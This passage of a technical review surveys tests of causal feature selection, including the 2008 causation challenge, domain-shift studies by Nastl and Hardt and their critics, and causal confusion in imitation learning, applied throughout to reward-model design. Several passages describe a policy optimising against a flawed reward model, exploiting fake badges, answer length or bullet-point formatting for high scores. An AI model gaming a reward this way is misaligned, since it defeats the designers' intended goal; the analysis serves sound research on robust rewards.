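Yu and colleagues expect selecting causes to make predictions more robust, among other benefits. For example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer, but they will predict it less well if smokers start hiding the stains, while smoking itself will remain a good predictor. The survey's software package, CausalFS, lets researchers compare many of the selection algorithms on the same simulated and real data, but testing robustness requires test data in which something has changed since training.

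A 2008 contest provided such data. *Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008) describes its four tasks, each with training data from a "natural" distribution and three test sets. One test set came from the same distribution, and the organisers had manipulated some of the variables in the other two. Entrants had to predict a yes-or-no target and list the variables they used.

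*LUCAS and LUCAP*, the organisers' guide to two practice datasets, explains the manipulations using a larger version of the lung-cancer graph, with invented probabilities. These imply that 86% of smokers in the natural data have cancer, against 33% of non-smokers. Coughing looks just as informative, with cancer in 89% of people who cough and 39% of those who don't. Deciding by coin toss who smoked would leave the rates for smokers and non-smokers unchanged, but deciding by coin toss who coughed would give people who cough and people who don't the same cancer rate, the overall 74%.

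Manipulating a variable removes the arrows pointing into it but keeps the arrows pointing out of it. In the first manipulated test set, the organisers manipulated smoking, yellow fingers, fatigue and attention disorder. Fatigue then carried no information about cancer, but smoking still did, as did coughing, which was not manipulated, and allergy, which helps to explain a cough. In the second, they manipulated every variable except cancer, and only its direct causes, smoking and genetics, remained informative. A perfect blanket search on the training data would return smoking, genetics, coughing, fatigue and allergy. These are the right variables for the natural test data, but too many for either manipulated test set.

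This design requires a known graph. *Causality challenge* (Guyon, 2008), the call for entries, announced that some of the data would come from real sources. The organisers added artificial variables, called probes, to the real data, computing them from the real variables with some noise. A probe could be correlated with the target but could never cause it, so any model that relied on probes lost accuracy once the organisers had manipulated them all. This test was more lenient than the full manipulation, because real variables that were not causes stayed as they were and could still help prediction. Two of the four tasks, SIDO and CINA, used probes.

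The organisers ranked entrants by their average AUC over a task's three test sets. They also scored how well an entrant's list separated the variables that were still useful from the rest, or real variables from probes, but this score did not affect the ranking.

A similar test on the rating example shows what it would favour. Suppose an organiser replaced every input with an independent random value of variance 1, and raters responded to correctness and length as before. The mean squared errors of three models would be:

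| Model's prediction of the rating | Natural data | All inputs manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5C + 0.25L + 0.5B (uses the badge) | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| C + 0.5L (all direct causes) | 1 | 1 |
| C (the intended reward) | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The manipulation reveals that the badge is a spurious feature. But the model that has learned the raters' preference for length scores higher than the intended reward on both test sets, so this kind of contest would rank it higher.

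### A simple ranking does well

*Feature Ranking Using Linear SVM* (Chang and Lin, 2008) describes a competition entry that did not try to find causes. Chang and Lin trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, and ranked the variables by the size of their weights. They then retrained it on the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on of the ranked variables. They didn't use the information provided about which variables the organisers had manipulated. The method came first on the REGED and CINA datasets, second on SIDO and third on MARTI.

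Each pair in the table below gives the AUC of Chang and Lin's entry, followed by the organisers' estimate of the best score possible for someone who knew the true causal relationships.

| Task | Variables | Training records | Natural | First manipulation | Second manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGED | 999 | 500 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.95 |
| SIDO | 4,932 | 12,678 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
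| CINA | 132 | 16,033 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.89 |
| MARTI | 1,024 | 500 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.83 |

The ranking rule helped, since a third of the average came from the natural test set, where ordinary prediction is enough. Entrants could also submit predictions for a series of nested sets of variables, and the organisers counted whichever set did best on the test data. On CINA's second manipulated test set, Chang and Lin's classifier scored best with only four variables, reaching 0.82 compared with 0.61 when it used all 132. Yet cross-validation on the training data favoured 64 variables, so a developer without access to manipulated data would have had no reason to stop at four.

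The score of 0.82 was also sensitive to the training settings. When Chang and Lin repeated the analysis after the contest with a slightly different penalty for training errors, the AUC on CINA's natural test set stayed at 0.97, but on the second manipulated set it fell from 0.82 to 0.64. This is an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, and it came from a choice that most developers would consider unimportant. Chang and Lin warn that a variable ranked high in their list is not necessarily a cause. On the natural data, most of the variables they used were a mix of the target's direct causes and direct effects.

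### Why causal selection gave so little benefit

Cawley, who won the other two tasks, did try causal selection. *Causal & Non-Causal Feature Selection for Ridge Regression* (Cawley, 2008) used the same classifier throughout, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, and changed only how its inputs were chosen. Causal selection was not significantly more accurate than non-causal selection or using every variable, and Cawley's winning entry on SIDO used them all.

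The slides for Cawley's talk at the contest give the AUC for each way of choosing inputs. On the manipulated test sets of two tasks, the results were:

| Inputs | REGED, first | REGED, second | CINA, first | CINA, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Non-causal selection | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Estimated Markov blanket | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
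| Estimated direct causes and effects | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Estimated direct causes only | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Best possible with the true causal relationships | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

If the causal estimates had been correct, using only direct causes should have done well after the second manipulation. On CINA it did no better than guessing. The last row shows that using the true causal relationships helped a great deal, so the theory behind the contest was sound, but the algorithms could not recover those relationships from the training data. Cawley's slides are accordingly more positive than the paper. In them, Cawley calls the contest a convincing case for causal selection, while noting that it is "rather difficult".

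The difficulty seems to have been telling the target's direct causes from its direct effects, judging by the numbers of variables selected. On CINA, the search found about 21 direct causes and effects on average but identified only one of them as a cause. On REGED, it found about nine and identified one or two as causes. As Aliferis and colleagues explain, several graphs can imply exactly the same independences but differ in the direction of some arrows, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them.

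In the rating example, the independences are enough to identify the badge as an effect. Correctness and length are unrelated overall but become related once the rating is known, which happens only if both arrows point into the rating. If the badge were another cause of the rating, it would be unrelated to correctness, but the two are correlated, so the arrow must run from the rating to the badge. If correctness also affected length, because correct answers take more words, correctness and length would be related from the start. A graph in which the badge causes the rating would then fit the independences as well as the true graph does.

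Brown and Tsamardinos (2008), in *A Strategy for Making Predictions Under Manipulation*, used the kind of method that the contest seemed to call for. They first searched for the target's Markov blanket, allowing for some violations of faithfulness, such as causes that only work together. They then reduced the problem to a manageable size, worked out the arrows in the causal graph and their directions, and tried to identify which arrows were not due to a hidden common cause. Finally, they chose the blanket that would remain after the manipulation. An error at any stage affects the later ones. They concluded that the results showed weaknesses as well as strengths in the best causal discovery methods of the time.

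The organisers reached a similar view. *Challenges in causality* (CNRS, 2008), the summary of a talk on the results, reports that over 50 teams took part and calls causal discovery from observational data "not an impossible task, but a very hard one".

Entrants had to infer causal direction from the data, but developers of reward models can often use the order of events instead. The contest is more like imitation learning, where the order of events helps less.

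### Scoring the role of each variable

A more recent contest explicitly scored the direction of causation. CrunchDAO's *Breaking New Ground in Causal Discovery* (2025) reports that about 2,000 people took part over three months, working with 25,000 datasets and submitting more than 3,500 models. In each dataset, a variable X causes a variable Y. CrunchDAO's rules required entrants to submit a causal graph, from which the organisers worked out the role of every other variable. The eight possible roles include a cause of Y, a consequence of Y, a consequence of X, and a confounder, which causes both X and Y.

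The organisers compared these roles with the true ones and averaged the accuracy over the eight roles, so that common roles didn't dominate the score. An entrant who gave every variable the same role would score 12.5%. This test is stricter than the one by Aliferis and colleagues, because a method that confuses a cause with an effect loses marks.

In the rating example, if X were length and Y the rating, the correct answer would be that correctness is a cause of Y, the badge is a consequence of Y, and formatting is a consequence of X. An entry that got all three right would have solved the discovery problem completely, but the designers would still have to decide whether to reward length.

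### Physical interventions on genes

Simulated data contain only the complications that someone thought to include. Experiments on living cells avoid this limitation. A biologist can delete a gene, measure how the activity of the other genes changes, and compare the result with a method's predictions. Wu and colleagues used held-out gene deletions in yeast to check their Bayesian method this way.

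These experiments show whether one gene influences another, but the methods are meant to identify direct causes. If deleting gene A changes gene B, A influences B, but perhaps only through other genes. In that case, a method that reported A as a direct cause would be wrong but scored as correct. Conversely, a direct cause may seem to have no effect if another gene compensates for its loss, as in the control systems that Kennaway studied. Counting confirmed predictions also doesn't show how many real causes a method missed.

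Someone optimising against a reward, though, often cares about the total effect of a change. If adding headings raises the rating, a policy can exploit this whether raters like headings themselves or like them because they make an answer look thorough. The equivalent of a gene deletion would be to compare two answers that differ only in their headings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend this kind of comparison.

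### Variables that already have names

In all these tests, someone had already defined the variables, such as whether a person smokes or how active one gene is. The algorithm only had to pick out the causes among them. Most reward models and policies instead take in pixels, tokens or a network's internal activations, which do not come as a list of meaningful variables.

Aliferis and colleagues also used some real datasets that were closer to this. Four consisted of documents, with a variable for each word, and one consisted of images of handwritten digits, with pixels among its raw inputs. But those datasets had no known causal graph, so they could only be used to test prediction. The tests of causal recovery used variables that were separate by construction, each with its own node in the graph.

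MARTI, a task in the 2008 contest, gives some idea of what happens when the measurements are noisier. The organisers took the 999 variables of REGED and added 25 calibration variables whose true value was zero. They arranged all 1,024 in a 32-by-32 grid and added noise to the training data that was similar at neighbouring positions. Chang and Lin reached the top quarter of entries only after filtering out this noise, and Cawley also modelled it before selecting any variables. Both could do this because they knew the grid's layout.

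A network's activations usually have no such layout. Correctness may be spread over thousands of units, many of which also respond to length. A search for the rating's Markov boundary among those units could still return a valid one, but developers could not keep correctness and reject length by choosing among units.

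## Tests on real datasets that change between domains

The tests in the previous section had known answers because researchers built the data or intervened on the system. Ordinary datasets rarely come with a causal graph, but many cover several regions, hospitals or groups of people, which this literature calls domains instead of environments. Researchers can train a model in some domains and test it in another to see whether restricting its inputs to causes of the target helps.

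Theory gives a reason to expect that it should. The predictor that uses the direct causes of the target has the lowest possible worst-case error if the inputs include all of those causes and the mechanism that produces the target never changes, while everything else may change by any amount. But a new domain is seldom the worst case. In the rating example, the model that uses the badge has a mean squared error of 0.25 + 0.25v, where v is the variance of the badge noise. It was trained on data with v = 1, and it is more accurate than C + 0.5L, whose error is 1, as long as v is below 3.

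### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared causal and non-causal inputs on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most of the tasks came from the TableShift benchmark. In one task, models trained on data from most of the United States predicted whether employed people in New England earned more than $56,000.

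Nobody knows the true causal graphs for these data, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. The table shows their groups for predicting diabetes, a task in which models were trained on white respondents to a US health survey and tested on respondents of other races.

| Group | Rule for inclusion | Features in the diabetes task |
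|---|---|---|
| Causal (4) | almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | education, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal (17, including those 4) | may affect the target, even if the target may also affect it | also body mass index, income, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health, access to a doctor and others |
| Anti-causal (6) | the target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, time since a cholesterol check, past stroke, heart disease, health insurance |
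| Other (2) | no clear causal link | state, survey year |

The causal list excludes even obesity, a major risk factor for diabetes, because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Nastl and Hardt hoped the arguably causal list would include all the real causes in the data, and accepted that it would also include some features that are partly effects.

For each list, they trained boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed to withstand a change of domain, about 42,000 models in all. They tuned every method on held-out data from the training domains, so no method could adjust to the new domain.

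In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate both inside and outside the training domains, allowing for statistical error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and models with only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal models essentially predicted the more common answer for everyone. Compared with the accuracy of models with all the features, their accuracy fell significantly more in the new domain in seven tasks. It fell less only for hospital mortality, where the causal models were predicting the more common answer.

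Some of these differences are small. In Nastl and Hardt's diabetes plots, accuracies range from roughly 87.2% to 87.8% in the training domain and from 82.5% to 83.5% outside it. Most respondents don't have diabetes, so always predicting "no" already gives high accuracy. But the ranking stayed the same when they used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the groups with and without the condition.

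Five tasks included features that are clearly effects of the target. Used alone, these features did no better in the training domain than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly outside it. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. This can happen when one answer is much more common than the other, because a weakly predictive feature may never move the predicted probability past 50% by itself but can do so in combination with other features.

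### Causal algorithms on the same tasks

Nastl and Hardt also tested methods that train models to be invariant across domains. These methods need at least two training domains with enough data, which eight tasks provided. They included IRM and REx, which penalises differences in loss between domains. None improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. In several tasks, their accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models trained on one of the two hand-made causal lists. Nastl and Hardt say this could mean that the methods had found similar features, or just that the methods predicted poorly.

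Causal discovery algorithms usually found no causes. ICP found at least one in one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run it. The PC algorithm, which infers a graph from conditional independences, found at least one in four of 14 tasks, and FCI, a version of PC that allows for hidden common causes, in one of 14. For diabetes, both PC and FCI selected high blood pressure as the only cause, although Nastl and Hardt class it as an effect. For unemployment, PC selected a person's occupation, which is plausible, and how much the person had worked recently, which is a consequence of being unemployed.

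These runs were not ideal for PC and FCI. The tables mixed numbers with categories, so Nastl and Hardt cut each continuous variable into five bins before testing for independence. Conditioning on a bin controls for the variable only roughly, which can leave associations that cause errors in the algorithm's output. Still, a developer with real records would face the same choice.

### Checks on the hand-made lists

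Because any sorting of features by hand will contain mistakes, Nastl and Hardt also removed features from the causal lists one at a time and added features to the arguably causal lists one at a time. In 14 tasks they also tried 500 random subsets of the features. Except in one task, no reduced set did significantly better in the new domain than all the features.

The exception was ASSISTments, where models predict whether a student will answer an online exercise correctly at the first attempt. The models were trained on data from about 700 schools and tested on ten others. Every subset of features that beat the full set left out the skill that the exercise tests, such as rounding. That skill surely affects whether a student answers correctly, so the only feature whose removal helped was one of the clearest causes in the study.

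Nastl and Hardt don't explain this, but they note that the mix of skills differed greatly between the training and test schools. A model trained on few exercises for a skill will estimate that skill's difficulty badly. The theory assumes that the model has learned the true relation between the target and its causes, but with finite data, including a real cause can make predictions worse when its values move into a range with little training data.

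### Did the data meet the theory's conditions?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that these datasets could not have shown an advantage for causal inputs. Nastl and Hardt had followed their main experiments by measuring concept shift, which is how much each feature's relation to the target changes between domains. Machlanski and colleagues looked at those measurements for income, public health coverage and voting, three of the tasks where causal features had lost by the widest margins.

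Many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal had shifted the most. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision or thinking in the health-coverage task. Many non-causal features had barely shifted. A model with all the features could rely on these stable ones, so it is no surprise that it did better.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were hidden common causes. The result could also come from measuring one feature at a time, because in theory it is the target's relation to all its causes *together* that is stable. As in the earlier rating examples, if length and correctness are correlated, leaving out length distorts the coefficient on correctness, so that coefficient can change between domains just because the correlation does.

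Nastl and Hardt agree that their results do not contradict the theory. They interpret the results as showing that its assumptions seldom hold in data like these, and they point out that social scientists don't expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less so in California. The two sides differ mainly over whether the study tested causal prediction at all. For someone choosing inputs to a reward model, that dispute may matter less than the finding both sides accept, which is that many of the features that careful people with access to the research literature listed as causes did not have a stable relation to the target.

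To show when causal inputs do win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated a target

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal input, r is a set of non-causal inputs, and a and b are fixed. The training data had s = 1. When the test data also had s = 1, a regression on all the inputs was more accurate than one on x alone. When the test data had s = −1, so that every non-causal relation reversed, the regression on x alone was more accurate.

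The causal input alone can have a lower error even without a complete reversal. If there is a single r with variance 1 that is unrelated to x, the mean squared error is 1 + b²(1 − s)² with both inputs and 1 + b²s² with x alone, so x alone does better when s is below a half. But the equation, read literally, makes r a cause of y whose effect changes between domains. The simulation therefore shows that unstable inputs are risky, which nobody disputes, but it assumes that the unstable inputs are the non-causal ones.

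Nastl and Hardt's simulations included causes, effects and common causes. Using all the features was best there too, except when a strong shift affected only the target's effects.

### Causes that nobody recorded

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of non-causal inputs to hidden common causes whose distribution changes between domains. They prove that a model then cannot do well using only invariant relationships and needs ones specific to each environment. They also show that proxies for the hidden causes can help.

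The rating example shows this if the site does not record length. Suppose the variance of length rises from 1 in the training data to 4 in a new section. The error of a model that uses only correctness rises from 1.25 to 2, while the error of C + 0.25M, which uses formatting as a stand-in for length, rises only from 1.13 to 1.31. Formatting reduces the effect of the change only as long as it correlates with length, and a policy that adds bullet points to short answers would break that correlation.

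Reddy and colleagues ran experiments with Nastl and Hardt's feature lists. In new domains, boosted trees were 69.9% accurate with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. A plain neural network was 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3% accurate, respectively. Most of the gain came from moving from the causal features to the arguably causal ones. Effects and correlates added little, which suggests that the causal lists did worse largely because they left out real causes.

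### When a few labels from the new domain are available

All these comparisons assume that the developer has no labels from the new domain. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask what causal knowledge adds when a few such labels are available. They study linear regression with plenty of data from the old domain and n labelled records from the new one. They represent causal knowledge as a list of input sets that might be invariant, each with a model trained on the old data.

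Their example is a disease Y with two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise

X₄ = Y + noise

X₁, X₂ and the noise terms all have variance 1. In the new domain something raises X₁, X₂ and X₃ by an amount t each, over and above any change that reaches X₃ through Y. The mechanism behind X₄ stays as it was. Models trained on the old data then have these errors:

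| Inputs | Mean squared error in the new domain |
|---|---|
| all four | 1/3 + t²/9 |
| both causes and the stable symptom X₄ | 1/2 |
| both causes | 1 |
| X₁ only | 2 + t² |

Using all the variables is best while t is below about 1.22, and using the causes plus the stable symptom is best above that. The two causes alone are never the best choice. The last row shows what ICP would give if the old data came from two domains that differed only in X₁. ICP would correctly report X₁ as a cause, but the resulting model's error grows without limit because it leaves out another cause that shifts.

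Kostin and colleagues use labels from the new domain to choose a row, because data from the old domain can't determine which one applies. Their procedure fits a model to half of the new records and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. If no candidates remain, it returns the model fitted to the new data. Otherwise, it uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates into a single predictor, discards those far from that predictor, and repeats until it removes no more candidates.

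What matters is the gap in error, in the new domain, between the best candidate and the others. If the best candidate is accurate and there are m candidates, the procedure can match it once the gap exceeds roughly

log(m) / n

times a constant. This also requires enough old data, inputs whose distribution has not changed too drastically, and a minimum number of new records that grows with the number of inputs. With 16 candidates and 100 new labels, the expression comes to about 0.03. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new labels can require a gap on the order of the square root of that, about 0.17.

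Kostin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better with two candidates. If the gap is smaller than a constant divided by n, every algorithm sometimes has an excess error of at least an eighth of the gap, even with unlimited old data. Whether longer lists require the extra factor of log(m) is an open question.

Large shifts make the choice easier, because the errors of the unstable candidates grow with t² and a few labels are enough to reject them. After a very small shift, the model with all the inputs is still good. Medium shifts are the most difficult. In simulations of the disease example with four new labels, the procedure did worse at these shifts than the best invariant model. Longer lists of candidates widened the gap, while using eight labels removed much of it.

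On real data, ICP's test may not produce a useful list of candidate feature sets. In an experiment on gene activity, the test accepted no set, so Kostin and colleagues had to use all 512 subsets of nine genes as candidates.

### Image benchmarks without reversals

Researchers had the same argument earlier about images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which runs competing algorithms under the same conditions. The paper compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, with three rules for choosing each algorithm's settings. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the state of the art on all seven. Many earlier reports of progress had compared methods under inconsistent conditions.

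Later work questioned the datasets. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* uses the example of a model trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand, which learns to recognise cows by the grass. Testing the model on photographs of cows on sand would reveal the mistake, but testing it on new photographs of cows on grass would not.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) identifies when a change of domain reliably tests whether a model has learned causes. One sufficient condition is that the non-causal correlations reverse or become much noisier in the new domain. In such a test, the models that rely most on the misleading correlation will be the most accurate in the old domain and among the least accurate in the new one. But in many benchmarks, models that do better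 in the old domain also do better in the new one, a pattern called accuracy on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that these benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test.

An average can also hide such shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of images that reverse the usual pattern, so that higher accuracy in the old domain goes with *lower* accuracy in the new one. They found such groups, sometimes containing more than half of the test set. Because the search looks for exactly this reversal, the result shows that such failures exist but not how often a user would meet them. The groups were semantically coherent, though, which makes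 chance a less likely explanation.

Causal methods can fail when a correlation reverses between training and test. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), models had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images. The colour matched the label in 90% and 80% of the images in two training environments, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 27.2% accuracy on the test images, and IRM did worse because it enforced an invariance that suits a different causal structure. A method that first inferred the structure from the data reached 45.2%. Guessing would score about 50%, so even the best of these models was using colour.

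Counting only tests with reversals as valid also risks circularity, because such tests favor causal methods by design. Nastl and Hardt think that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where the methods help, which seems fair when the aim is to predict income in another region. The right test depends on what will happen to the inputs once the model is in use.

### Average accuracy when a policy searches for high scores

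None of these studies trained a policy against a learned reward, so we can only infer what they imply for rewards. The closest case is one that Nastl and Hardt mention as a possible success for causal modelling. Researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk and could be treated at home. Patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model that learned to associate asthma with lower risk would be accurate in any hospital with the same practice, but would fail if someone used it to send asthmatic patients home.

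The domains in the benchmarks differ for reasons unrelated to the model, such as geography, so the differences don't target the model's mistakes. A policy trained on a reward model is optimized for high scores. If the policy can change an input that the reward model wrongly uses, training rewards it for changing that input as much as possible. This resembles the strong, targeted shifts under which causal inputs performed best in the simulations.

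The rating example shows how misleading an average can then be. Take 1,000 new answers, of which ten have a fake badge worth 10 points, and pick the one with the highest score. If all the variables are normally distributed, the results are approximately:

| Score | Mean squared error in predicting ratings | Average correctness of the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5C + 0.25L + 0.5B (uses the badge) | 0.75 | 1.2 |
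| C + 0.5L (all direct causes) | 1 | 2.9 |
| C (the intended reward) | 1.25 | 3.2 |

The two columns rank the scores in opposite orders. Ten fakes barely affect an average over 1,000 answers, but each fake badge adds 5 points to its answer's score, so the top answer almost always has a fake badge. The badge model would rank higher on a benchmark that reported average accuracy.

The size of the shift depends on what the policy can change and how hard it searches. Under a strong KL penalty or light optimisation, the benchmark results may be a fair guide. To test under a stronger shift, developers could let a policy search against the reward, collect new ratings of the answers it finds, and use those ratings to compare candidate sets of inputs. If the search has changed a wrong input a lot, the gaps between candidates should be large, and Kostin and colleagues' analysis suggests that few ratings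 would be needed. New ratings from the same raters would reveal mistaken reliance on the badge, but not the unwanted weight on length.

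## Experiments on policies that learn from the wrong inputs

A policy can change its own inputs even if it isn't searching for high scores. Each action affects what the policy observes next, so its observations in use depend on its own behaviour, whereas its training data depended on the expert's. An input that merely correlated with the expert's actions can become useless as soon as the policy takes over.

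*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined neural networks that learn to drive from the same demonstrations. The first network's input images show the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well. But the first has learned to brake when the light is on, and on the road the light comes on only after the network brakes. The second drives well despite having less information, because it had to learn to brake for pedestrians.

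To test this, they used five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves more accurately but played worse.

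De Haan and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues' driving results from a realistic video game. Some policies received only overhead images, while others also received the car's past positions, which show whether it has been braking or turning.

| Inputs | Validation perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
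| Images only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policies with more information had lower perplexity, meaning they predicted the demonstrations better, but they drove only about half as far. Copying past actions is a likely explanation, though these figures alone can't confirm it. The collision counts also varied widely.

### Searching over input masks

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose treats every input as either a cause of the expert's actions or not. A mask G records one such guess as a list of ones and zeros, so n inputs have 2ⁿ possible masks. Training a separate policy for each would take too long. Instead, they train a single network

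predicted action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where X is the list of inputs and ⊙ multiplies the two lists element by element, which sets the masked inputs to zero. The network also receives G itself, so it can tell a masked input from one whose value happens to be zero. Training uses a new random mask each time, and the network learns to act as a different policy for each mask.

The next step is to choose a mask, which they do in one of two ways:

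- *Expert queries.* Run the policies to collect new states, pick the states where different masks lead to the most disagreement, and ask the expert what to do there. A mask scores well if its policy predicts the expert's answers.
- *Episode returns.* Let the policy for one mask act for a whole episode and record the total reward. Repeat this with other masks.

In both cases, a linear regression estimates how much each input improves the score when a mask includes it. The search then tries masks with the more useful inputs more often, and finally keeps every input with a positive weight. The regression estimates only n weights, even though there are 2ⁿ masks. Because it averages over many masks, it can find inputs that are useful only together. In the earlier example where an answer's tone must match the prompt's, tone would help in every mask that also included the prompt, so both would get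 positive weights.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by returns found the correct mask. After tens of episodes, its policies performed almost as well as policies trained without the previous action as an input. GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Searching by expert queries raised rewards only part of the way to that level, but it needed few queries. DAgger, the standard method of asking an expert to label the states a policy reaches, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards.

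For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The training encouraged each number to represent a separate property of the scene. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Compression itself lowered performance somewhat. With the compressed images, the search by returns removed the harm done by the added symbol in Pong and UpNDown, and reduced it in Enduro. In Pong, the search kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to agreement with the expert being an imperfect guide to reward.

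The search depends on each input representing one thing. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs by a random rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 when the search used returns, and from −140 to −165 when it used expert queries. After the rotation, no mask can remove the previous action without also removing part of the car's position and speed.

### Why the demonstrations were not enough

De Haan and colleagues also checked whether a method that only analyses recorded data could have found the right mask. The PC algorithm would ask whether an input gives any further information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. They estimated this in MountainCar, in bits:

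| Input | Information about the action | Further information, given the previous state and action |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The previous action looks like a cause in the first column, while all three inputs look irrelevant in the second. In the second column, the true value for the previous action is zero because it is already known, so 0.027 is estimation error, and the values for the real causes are even smaller.

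This happens because the previous state and action completely determine the car's next state, so observing it adds no information. Faithfulness therefore fails, as it will in any task where part of the state follows from the past by fixed rules. As in the control systems that Kennaway studied, more recordings of the same kind would not help. De Haan and colleagues also tried starting the search from the masks that best fitted the demonstrations. This gave little advantage beyond the early episodes, so the gains came from the queries and returns.

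Expert queries help to find the inputs that the expert responds to, while returns favour the inputs that earn the most reward, whether or not the expert used them. In the earlier packing example, returns would favour looking at the item, even though the expert had read the code on the box. The search by returns uses information about the designers' goal that the demonstrations lack, but it needs a reward that the designers already trust. If the returns came from a reward model that gave high scores to fake badges, the search would keep whatever inputs helped a policy to produce them.

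### Causal confusion or ordinary distribution shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute that these failures are causal. In the tasks that de Haan and colleagues built, the learner sees every variable that influences the expert, so the demonstrations show the same relation between states and actions as an experiment that set the states. With unlimited data covering every state, and a network flexible enough to represent the expert's policy, plain imitation would recover that policy. On this view, the failures come from limited data or limited models, and feedback makes them worse because one wrong action leads to an unfamiliar state, where further mistakes are more likely.

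If a policy makes a mistake on a fraction ε of the expert's states, its total number of mistakes over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε. Training on the states that the policy itself reaches can reduce this to about Tε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the total can fall from 1,000 mistakes, one at every step, to about one.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. In the easy case, the model can represent the expert's policy, and more data is enough. In the hard case, the model can't represent it and the policy reaches states the expert never visited, so developers have to ask the expert again. In the middle case, the model is imperfect but the expert visited every relevant state at least occasionally. Developers can then use a simulator to find which states the policy reaches and give more weight to demonstrations from those states, without asking the expert anything new.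 Spencer and colleagues found that common imitation benchmarks belong to the easy case and that plain imitation does very well on them.

This objection explains part of the original evidence, since on some tasks the networks that saw the previous action caught up when they had enough demonstrations. It also means that developers who can collect data from the states a policy will reach may not need to know which inputs are causes. But Spencer and colleagues accept that imitation can fail even with unlimited data if an unrecorded variable influences the expert.

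A simple version of the brake-light example shows when a policy will learn to rely on the hazard rather than the light. Suppose a hazard appears or disappears with a 5% chance at each step, and the expert brakes exactly when there is a hazard. The light shows whether the expert braked at the previous step, so in the demonstrations it matches the correct action 95% of the time. If the camera always shows the hazard, braking for hazards is correct every time, and a flexible network with enough data will learn that rule instead of following the light.

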